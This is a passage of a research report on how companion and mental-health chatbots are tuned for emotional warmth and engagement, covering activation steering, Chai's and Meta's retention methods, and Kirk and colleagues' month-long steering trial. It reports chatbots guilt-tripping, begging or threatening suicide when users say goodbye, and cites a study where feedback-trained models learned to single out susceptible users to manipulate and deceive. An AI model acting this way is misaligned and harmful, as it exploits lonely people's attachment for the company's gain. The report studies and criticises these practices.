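This resistance matters most to users who want less warmth. Suppose a woman notices she has been cancelling dinners to talk to her companion app and asks it to be more businesslike. A prompted chatbot would probably comply, but a strongly steered one might agree and still sound as tender as before. She would have to leave the app or persuade the company to change the setting.

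Users sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its system prompt, and an instruction to sound hurt at every goodbye would reveal the company's intention. A steering vector adds no text to the conversation, so the chatbot has no such instruction to repeat. The company's own configuration files would still contain the setting.

### A setting for each person or moment

In their main trial, Kirk and colleagues used one model and randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths for the month. A company could run a similar comparison on its customers and keep whichever strength made each of them stay longest. This is easier with steering than with prompts because strengths are numbers, so a company can try 0.4 between 0.3 and 0.5, whereas versions of a prompt have no such order.

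The company could also adjust the steering to the user's mood, as far as its software can infer that mood from what the user writes. This has good uses, and the EmoVec system already chooses its steering strength from the context.

The same ability would let a company make its chatbot most affectionate when a user is lonely and about to log off, or just before it offers a subscription, and cooler when that user mentions cancelling. Each reply might look reasonable on its own, and the user would have no consistent manner to compare it with. Banayeeanzade and colleagues caution, though not as a finding, that stressed or lonely people may be more susceptible to emotional cues and that long engagement may make them less critical. Kirk and colleagues' trial doesn't settle the question either, because each participant's setting stayed the same throughout the month.

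Deployers can already do this kind of personalisation with text. Their software can write a different system prompt for every user and replace it before every reply. Even with a fixed prompt, a chatbot responds to sadness in what the user writes. Steering lets deployers adjust the chatbot's emotional tone in finer steps and hold it more firmly.

### The case for writing a prompt instead

Anyone who can describe a manner can write a prompt for it, even for a closed model. If the tone is wrong, the company can edit a sentence. Prompts also often work better than steering, as the table shows. It compares prompts with difference-of-means vectors and with newer steering methods. Scores are comparable only within a row.

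| Test | Source | Prompt | Difference of means | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 87.3 | 74.6 | – |
| Emotion, Qwen3-8B (0–100) | Xenos and colleagues | 66.3 | 61.9 | 80.1 |
| Emotion, Gemma-2-9B (0–100) | Xenos and colleagues | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| Persona traits, Qwen2.5-7B (0–100) | Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM* | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |
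| AxBench concepts, Gemma-2-9B (0–2) | Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.08 | 0.32 | 1.12 |

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well a method can work any of 500 concepts into fluent and relevant replies. Simple steering vectors did badly on it, which did much to establish prompting as the leading method. The newer steering methods have since matched prompting, and some do better on emotions and personality. On AxBench itself, though, Xenos and colleagues' method still scores below prompting, with 0.84 against 1.03 on Gemma.

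Xenos and colleagues tuned their steering settings separately for each concept but compared the method with a single short instruction. A deployer who put the same effort into the prompt might well close the gap. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' best prompt included examples of the emotion and scored 10 points higher than their instruction alone.

Heyman and Vandeputte's method requires the deployer to have a prompt that works before making the steering vector. They found that a prompt asking for flattery changes the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at all at others, whereas an ordinary vector adds the same amount at every token. Their method learns how much to add at each token by imitating the activations of a model that has been given the prompt.

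A companion app also needs a chatbot that can play a character, not just express a mood. Bas and Novak tried to produce 50 behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, using both steering and prompting. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. On imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, because a steering vector can change the model's manner but can't supply biographical facts. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, against roughly 80 and 88 for prompted ones.

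Combining traits is also harder with vectors than with a prompt, which can ask for a companion who is playful, curious and affectionate. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried four ways of combining up to four vectors for writing style, and each trait became weaker as they added more vectors. Some vectors also lost much of their effect when the task changed from answering questions to writing emails or summaries.

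Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations in which the system prompt held up. Their own steering method ended level with it, and the other steering methods drifted. One might have expected steering to do better, because models can lose track of an early instruction in a long conversation. Subbiah and colleagues mention this drift as a weakness of prompts.

Prompting also compares better with steering in larger models, which follow instructions better. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the sentiment, topic and reading level of summaries in 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Steering had more effect than prompting on the small models, but about the same effect on the larger ones.

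### Training

A deployer who wants a chatbot to have the same temperament with every user can train it into the model. Maiya and colleagues wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona, trained the model on replies that fitted those statements, and then trained it further on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself. An AI judge found the trained models' replies more coherent than the steered models' in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The steered models often exaggerated; when asked about vaccines, the sarcastic one replied with capital letters and a string of hyphenated insults.

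Training doesn't always work so well. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests, the better of two training methods produced the intended emotion in 73.5 per cent of replies, about the same as the best steering vector that kept replies fluent and well below the best prompt. Steering is also easier to adjust. A company that finds its chatbot too clingy can reduce the steering strength instead of retraining the model or returning to an earlier version.

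### What is left for steering

Steering's main remaining advantage is that it alone lets a deployer adjust a chatbot's manner from one reply to the next in a way that users can't see or easily override. A deployer can also change a prompt at any moment, but users can sometimes read it and can often talk the model out of following it. Training leaves no instruction to read and holds up at least as well as steering when a user objects, but a deployer can't retrain a model between two messages. The evidence that steering withstands users' objections comes from one well-made vector at high strength and a few small models, so a hastily made vector might not withstand them.

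Companies that steer would probably keep their prompts too. Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining the two. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment of a summary about as much as steering alone did at 1.5, and low strengths do less damage to the text. In a companion app, the prompt would give the chatbot its name, history and habits, and the steering vector would set how tender it sounds.

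## Do companion and mental-health apps already use emotion to hold users?

Several popular companion apps use emotion to hold users. When a user says goodbye, their chatbots often respond by guilt-tripping the user, acting needy or dropping a teasing hint. In experiments, such replies delayed people's departure by up to a minute or so. Chai and Meta have also published how they tune chatbots to keep people talking or coming back. None of this evidence shows a company using steering vectors for this purpose.

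### How attachment becomes revenue

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish, a wellness companion, sold premium extras. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found that all five apps it tested had their own currency, which users could spend on things like gifts for the character or better AI-generated content. One, HiWaifu, played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat.

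More visits directly raise revenue for apps that show advertisements, and emotional intensity can do the same for apps that limit free messages. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) had an AI boyfriend who would get angry and block her. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

With a flat-fee subscription, by contrast, a user who chats for four hours a night is less profitable than one who chats for ten minutes, because the company pays for the computing behind every reply. The company mainly needs subscribers not to cancel. De Freitas and colleagues describe companion apps as having sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but losing many users in the long run, so users' attachment is valuable to the company even when long sessions are not.

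### Training chatbots to bring people back

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, published an early method for keeping users talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a small second model on records of the app's conversations to predict whether a user would carry on after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the second model scored highest. Like steering, this method doesn't change the chat model's parameters, but it can only choose among replies that the model would have written anyway.

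The company tested three versions of the second model on new users for 30 days, comparing each with the same chatbot without a second model. Favouring replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6 per cent longer and raised the share of users active on day 30 by 12.1 per cent. Favouring replies that users wouldn't ask the chatbot to redo made conversations only 3.6 per cent longer, but raised the day-30 share by 24.7 per cent. Combining the two raised that share by 30.3 per cent. Prolonging conversations and bringing users back a month later are therefore partly separate goals, and not annoying users seems to matter more for the second.

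Nothing in this method refers to emotion, but if guilt or tenderness made users reply, the app would have sent more of both without anyone at Chai asking for it. Irvine and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves. Retention has remained a stated aim at Chai Research, whose *AI Post Training* page advertises a talk by one of the company's researchers on "optimizing for user retention".

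Meta has since applied the idea on a larger scale, and it changed the chat model itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta trained a reward model to predict their choices, and trained the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. Meta also trained models on users' behaviour. Two of these, which predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, helped to select training examples.

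Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions of its chatbot model on randomly chosen users for a week each. Seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the chatbots, and 19.4 per cent in depth, which measures how much active users used them. The version that failed had been trained too hard against the reward model. It won 70.7 per cent of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, but depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

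A company ran these tests on its own product, and each lasted a week. Nie and colleagues set out to assess engagement, safety and how well a character follows its description, so the tests don't show whether users became less lonely or more dependent.

Training on approval can also teach a model to manipulate a small share of users, which such averages would hide. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Real people may not respond as the simulated users did. Meta's process is also less exposed to this problem, because its main reward came from trained annotators rather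 than from users.

### What a chatbot does when the user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of conversations in the most engaged groups. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

To test how the apps respond to a goodbye, the team had GPT-4o play the user. It chatted with each companion for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no real user wrote them. Two of the researchers sorted the replies, 200 from each of six apps. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai, 13.5 for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4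 per cent excludes Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies the rate was 31 per cent.

Of the five apps that manipulated users at all, Chai had the lowest rate, even though the company had published a method for raising retention. Training a chatbot for retention evidently doesn't have to make it pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

The researchers identified six tactics and tested five of them in experiments. The table's audit column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

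| Reply to a goodbye | Share in audit | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 s | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 s | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 s | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 s | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 s | 1.59 | 74 |
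| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | – | 16 s | 0.23 | 46 |

The figures for time and messages come from an experiment with 1,161 people. Each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of the tactics or a neutral farewell, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The best-known result, an "up to 14×" increase in engagement from manipulation, refers to the rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60 when the reply mentioned one more thing to say.

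Questionnaires linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger but found no link to enjoyment, which undercuts the assumption behind Chai's method. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. One, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, still promised to come back after eight in the evening.

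The comparison is weakened by the fact that the neutral reply closed the conversation, while the manipulative ones all called for a response. A friendly question, such as whether the user would like to talk tomorrow, would probably have delayed people too, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment shows that the manipulative replies hold people for a little while, but not how much of the delay came from emotional pressure.

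A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint. The hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it seems to work without much of a bond between the user and the chatbot.

For the last column of the table, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional company's app and rated how they would react. The needy and coercive replies made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had neither effect, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also the least risky for the company. But participants were reacting to a stranger's conversation, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may be more forgiving or more upset.

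In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) uses attachment theory to explain the needy replies. People seek comfort from attachment figures and feel driven to look after those who seem distressed. A companion that begs a user to stay appeals to both motives, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone in need. The experiment with Jessie gives this idea little support. Guilt explained none of the effect, and the reply that appealed most directly to the user's care was among the least effective. De Freitas predicts that such appeals work better on people who are already attached, which an experiment on strangers to Jessie could not have shown.

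### Accounts from inside the relationship

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, but he kept asking whether she really did or only needed him for something, and she "kept swearing" that she did. Another had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Others described companions that ended almost every message with a question, turned conversations about dinner sexual, or sulked about a real boyfriend.

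In the most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. A user of the platform had modelled the character on one in a book who had a mental illness, so the possessiveness may have come from the role, but the platform still let it make the threat.

The participants also described feeling comforted. One felt less alone while travelling because her companion recommended a real restaurant and made up a story about eating there on a business trip. An autistic man thought the $40 he paid was worth it because his companion invented a family that had misunderstood it too.

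The study had only 16 participants, some of whom the researchers found because they had posted publicly about their relationships, so we can't infer from it how common any of this is. The participants also chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker often write that companions are "designed" to hold on to users, but their evidence was transcripts and recollections, not the companies' instructions or training data. Six of the 16 had formed their relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the business model of companion apps can't be the whole explanation.

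In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted sessions as a new user of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, then subscribed and went through the steps for cancelling. They counted 276 "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by manipulating choices or information, whether or not the designer intended this. Many have nothing to do with emotion. The largest group was 53 cases of lopsided choices, such as a large subscribe button next to a tiny X.

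Other designs use the user's relationship with the companion to encourage spending and continued use. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion responds happily when the user buys something for it. Paradot tells users that it is forming memories of them, then offers an upgrade when they try to view those memories. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, users unlock features such as greater "intimacy" by raising the level of the relationship. When the researchers said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for an explanation, and Nomi's begged them not to go.

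Those last replies were single messages, which Rauh and colleagues say are not a systematic test of the models. The sessions were also too short to show how an app treats someone after six months. They do show that emotional pressure can also come from the app's interface, so a company can make the chatbot's messages less emotional and still put its sad face next to the cancel button.

### Mental-health apps

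A mental-health app has a better reason to be warm. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that the bond between therapist and patient (the therapeutic alliance) is one of the most robust predictors of whether people stick with treatment and improve. A kind, patient chatbot might similarly help someone keep doing her breathing exercises when they become dull.

The evidence that these apps help users is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. Vecchione and colleagues cite early studies of purpose-built chatbots, including a randomised trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot, that report fewer symptoms of depression and a bond resembling the alliance between therapist and patient. Company employees ran several of these studies. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion had better well-being afterwards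 than students who did not. He also reports experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, mainly because people felt heard. The relief was temporary and didn't build up over a week of daily use. In another study, texting a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

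Most of these comparisons are between a chatbot and no chatbot, a person, or another activity. To find out whether warmth keeps people in treatment, researchers would have to give two groups the same exercises from the same chatbot and vary only its warmth. Steering would suit such a trial well because it can change warmth by a set amount, but researchers would need to check that the advice stayed the same.

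The warmth that keeps people in treatment can also keep them as customers. Suppose a chatbot has won the trust of a man who is afraid of making phone calls. It could use that trust to get him to make one call a day, or to get him to renew his subscription. Treatment is supposed to end when he can use the phone without dread, but a company that earns from renewals then loses a customer. The company may not be able to tell from its usage figures whether the app is helping him, since a man who opens it every evening for six months could be practising for calls or avoiding them by talking about them.

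Flourish, a wellness and mental-health app, suggests that an app can be supportive without manipulating users into staying. When De Freitas and colleagues tested it, none of its 200 farewells was manipulative. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and had no premium extras to sell at the time. One app is too few to show whether the business model, the instructions or the choice of language model explains this result.

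Many people get emotional support from chatbots that weren't designed to provide it. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 American adults for up to six months, interviewing all of them and using diaries and focus groups with some. They had also invited users of mental-health apps, but every participant used general-purpose chatbots. Some participants couldn't afford therapy, and others didn't want to burden their friends. They valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged. The sessions recorded in the diaries lasted between 15 minutes and four hours.

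Several participants found it hard to stop. One told her chatbot to ask no more questions, and it still replied, saying it wouldn't bother her. A man who had cut back from several hours at a time noticed "a little bit of withdrawal". Another participant said the chatbot's questions made her spiral, and that a session with a human therapist then settled the matter.

Vecchione and colleagues attribute this to systems that companies optimise for engagement. The participants suspected the same, but neither they nor the researchers could see how the companies had trained the models. Training a chatbot to be helpful could also lead it to end every message with a question. The researchers disclose that they began the study believing current AI governance is inadequate for this kind of use, and they make no claims about clinical outcomes. The interviews do show that some people keep using a chatbot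 they find hard to leave, often because they have nothing better.

### Is any company known to steer?

The evidence above doesn't identify any company that uses steering vectors to set the emotional tone of a consumer product. It doesn't rule the practice out either, because most of these researchers could see only the chatbots' words and the apps' screens.

A clinging reply may come from the system prompt or from training, but it may also come from a character the user chose for that trait. Linky, for example, offers a category of "Yandere" characters, an anime type whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. De Freitas and colleagues tested randomly selected popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so some of the possessive farewells may have come from characters written to be possessive. They list optimisation, prompting and fine-tuning as possible causes and leave the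 question open.

The two companies that have published their methods describe techniques other than activation steering. Chai selected among finished replies, and Meta retrained its model. "Steerable" in the full title of Meta's paper refers to how well a character follows its written instructions, not to changes in the model's activations.

Meta could steer the models it deployed for these characters. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that Kirk and colleagues steered, and Meta's week-long tests on users could compare steering strengths as easily as model versions.

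## What happens to people who talk for a month to a chatbot steered to seek a relationship?

No company has published a comparison of steering strengths on its own customers, but Kirk and colleagues ran one with paid volunteers in the UK between April and June 2025. People who spent a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot liked it more than others liked a cold one. They also grew more attached to it and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their mental health and social lives ended up no better than those of people with a cold chatbot.

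### A month of weekday conversations

The main trial began with the same 2,028 UK adults who had answered the team's survey on AI companionship. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. They talked to the steered Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The team randomly assigned each person a steering strength, a subject and a memory setting. The steering strength was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each. Half the participants talked about their health, careers and relationships, and the other half discussed UK policies with a chatbot that argued in favour of them. Participants picked each day's topic from a list of 25. Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh every day. So one person might spend the month talking about her job with an affectionate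 chatbot that asked the next day how a meeting went, while another debated bus fares with a curt chatbot that had no record of their earlier conversations.

To test whether repeated conversations matter, a separate trial gave 1,506 other people a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and surveyed them again about a month later. The team recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within them.

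Most of the results compare participants whose chatbots were steered at positive strengths with those whose chatbots were steered at negative ones. They leave out the unsteered chatbot, partly because participants could more easily have changed its manner through conversation. Comparing the two steered groups makes the effects look larger than a company would get by adding warmth to an ordinary chatbot, because some of each difference comes from making the negatively steered chatbots colder than normal.

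### Liking fades, but not all the way

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. Over the month, they found the relationship-seeking chatbots 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful.

The relationship-seeking chatbots' lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, as people got used to them, while ratings of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. A company that picks the warmer of two replies because raters prefer it, or that tests a new version for a week, will therefore tend to overestimate how much its users will like the warmth later.

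The subject of conversation also mattered, sometimes more than the steering. The table gives average differences in points out of 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking compared with cold | Personal topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
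| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

Steering mainly changed what people thought the chatbot was. Discussing personal topics did more than steering to make people rely on it, and the gap in reliance between personal and political conversations widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

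People clearly noticed whether their chatbot had memory, but memory made little difference to any of this and didn't affect how much they liked the chatbot. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one were 13 points more likely to think it remembered them, apparently because of its warm manner.

### Sadness when it ends

Every Friday, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad about finishing that week's conversations. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and treat it as their main measure of attachment. Separation distress was 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots than with cold ones.

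The sadness also rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster at higher steering strengths. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid daily task, so some of the sadness may have been about the money or the routine. That can't explain the difference between the groups, though, since everyone was losing the same task.

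People felt less understood as the weeks passed, by 1.7 points a week, and the decline was slightly faster with the more relationship-seeking chatbots, although those still scored higher on this measure than the cold ones on average. Attachment also grows as novelty wears off in many good marriages, so that pattern alone needn't be a bad sign, but people in those marriages presumably come to feel better understood.

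Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the team also tested their behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave at once. Although they received no extra pay for the time it took, 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-conversation trial, which implies that roughly 28 per cent said goodbye in that trial.

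This test only partly supports the questionnaire results. People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, so the average difference between relationship-seeking and cold chatbots was not significant. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness. At the coldest setting, 16 per cent of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings.

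A company would probably care most about the effect on future demand. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their ratings at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. These ratings are stated intentions, and Kirk and colleagues didn't track who downloaded a companion app.

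### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a man who has stopped enjoying slot machines may still feel driven to play them.

Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's ratings over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and wanting by the person's answers to the Friday question about sadness. Liking and wanting both rose for 45 per cent of people and both fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23 per cent came to want it more but like it less, which the team treats as a sign of dependence forming.

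They express the added risk as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

There was one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a cold one, or about 43 per 1,000. The increase was the same for people who discussed personal topics rather than political ones. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and personal topics, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who had neither.

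An NNH of 11 means about 91 extra cases per 1,000 users. Kirk and colleagues also report that the odds of showing the pattern were 1.7 times as high in the exposed group. Together, these figures imply that about 180 in 1,000 people showed the pattern after discussing politics with a cold chatbot, and about 270 in 1,000 after discussing their lives with a relationship-seeking one. So most people who showed the pattern in the exposed group would probably have shown it anyway.

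The risks from warmth and personal topics seem to add together without amplifying each other, although Kirk and colleagues write that the effect "strengthens considerably" when the two conditions combine. Each condition alone carries a risk of 43 in 1,000. Those risks add up to about 87, close to the 91 in 1,000 when both are present. A companion app supplies both, since people use it to talk about themselves.

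"Harm" is a strong word for what the team counted. The classification depends on whether each rating trends up or down, not on how much, so it includes someone whose liking falls from 80 to 78 while their sadness rises from 20 to 23. The relationship-seeking chatbots also started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall, and even in the last conversation people found them more engaging than the cold ones. The results show that wanting and liking can move in opposite directions and that relationship-seeking makes this somewhat more common, but not that 91 in 1,000 people can't stop using a chatbot they dislike.

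### Why the middle setting did best

Liking, attachment and demand for future companionship were all highest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1. The curves that Kirk and colleagues fitted to the ratings have this form, with b, c and d all positive:

rating = a + bλ − cλ² − dλ³

When λ is small, the term bλ matters most and the rating rises. As λ approaches 1, the squared and cubed terms offset more of that rise, and the rating falls again. With made-up values of 6 for b, 2 for c and 3 for d, for example, the rating would be 2.1 points above the unsteered level at λ = 0.5 but only 1 point above it at λ = 1. The team tested only five strengths, so the true peak could lie somewhat to either side of 0.5.

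Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost but not quite human. Someone might enjoy a chatbot that asks about her sister but recoil when it describes a holiday with its own sister. This explanation is plausible, since steering also makes the model claim human experiences, but the team didn't test which part of the behaviour put people off. Garbled text is an unlikely cause, because people had rated the model about equally coherent across the range of λ. Flattery is harder to rule out, because sycophancy kept rising with λ.

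Attachment peaks well below the most affectionate setting, so a company that tuned its chatbot for attachment would stop there. The chatbot might then seem like just a friendly assistant, which would make the problem hard to notice.

Some effects peaked at moderate steering, but the belief that AI systems really are conscious, with feelings and self-awareness, rose linearly with steering strength. After a month, this belief was 4.9 points higher among people who talked to relationship-seeking chatbots than among those who talked to cold ones, though there was no clear difference after a single conversation. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious.

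### Better moods, but no better health

People who discussed personal topics recorded their mood before and after each conversation. Relationship-seeking chatbots left them feeling 2.5 points more positive than cold ones did, though the benefit shrank over the month.

The trial found no clear difference in emotional or social health between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and those who used cold ones. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connections before and after the trial, and the team combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The two groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05) in emotional health and 0.04 (±0.06) in social health. Those margins are narrow enough that the trial would probably have detected even a small average benefit or harm,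 but the averages could hide serious harm to a few people.

People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the conversations had harmed them, the team compared both groups with people from the single-conversation trial. Those who had discussed their own lives were no worse off than people who had hardly used the chatbot, while those who had discussed politics were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations did no harm themselves but took the place of something more useful. That interpretation relies on the non-random comparison between the trials. The printed figures also probably contain a mistake, since the benefit from discussing politics is given as 0.09 with a range of 0.08 to 0.25, and an estimate should normally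 be near the middle of its range.

### How close are ordinary chatbots to the peak?

Kirk and colleagues also measured relationship-seeking in 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. They sent each model 100 test prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama would at a steering strength of 0.28, with a likely range of 0.22 to 0.39.

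A steering level of 0.28 is about halfway between the unsteered model and the peak at 0.5, although the researchers describe it as close to the dose with the greatest effect. The trend is more worrying than the level. In the team's earlier tests, a full unit of steering added 2.39 points to a similar score, so a rise of 0.95 points a year corresponds to about 0.4 units of steering a year. The survey stops in 2025, but if the scales match and the trend continued, the median model would have passed 0.5 during 2026.

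The survey tested models on single replies, without the instructions a companion app would add, which could easily move a model further up the scale. Two models with equal scores may also seek a relationship in different ways, such as through jokes or declarations of love. Participants in the trial talked only to Llama, and no group used a strength of 0.28, so the effects of these 100 models on people are inferred from their scores.

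### From a paid trial to a companion app

Random assignment makes it very likely that the steering caused the differences between the groups. It is less clear what the same steering would do in a commercial app.

The trial's biggest limitation is that participants couldn't decide how long to talk. They earned £12 an hour for short sessions on fixed days, and dropout rates didn't depend on the type of chatbot. The trial therefore can't show whether steering makes people open an app more often or talk to it late into the night, which is the effect a company would look for and critics fear. Fixed sessions may also have prevented the heaviest use, where any harm would be most likely. On the other hand, participants were paid to keep talking to a chatbot even if they found it dull, when an ordinary user could have deleted it. Some of the wanting without liking might never develop in people who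 were free to leave.

The participants came from the general population, and most were not looking for a companion. Lonely people who seek one out might respond more strongly. The chatbot was a text-only model from 2024, with no face, voice or notifications. Newer models write better, which could make the warmth more convincing, or make the cold versions more enjoyable too.

All the outcomes except the goodbye test are self-reported, and most of the differences are small. A difference of six points out of 100 on a question about sadness is hard to connect to anything a user's family would notice. But for a company with millions of users, a shift of that size in their intention to come back could be worth a lot of money.

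The trial also does not show that steering affects people differently from other ways of making a chatbot warm. A prompt or training run that produced the same replies would presumably have the same effects.

### What other studies found

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*, a 2025 review of research on relationships, describes a similar trial by OpenAI and MIT. For four weeks, 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. The versions varied in whether people typed or talked, how engaging the chatbot's voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever version they had.

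In both trials, the chatbot's design had little effect on loneliness within a month. Their results on attachment seem to conflict, but the OpenAI and MIT trial varied the voice and the topic and did not directly change how much the chatbot sought a relationship. It also had fewer people in each group, so it could more easily have missed an effect of a few points. Its finding about heavy users fills a gap left by Kirk and colleagues' fixed sessions, but it doesn't establish cause, because people who are already lonely or struggling may talk to chatbots more.

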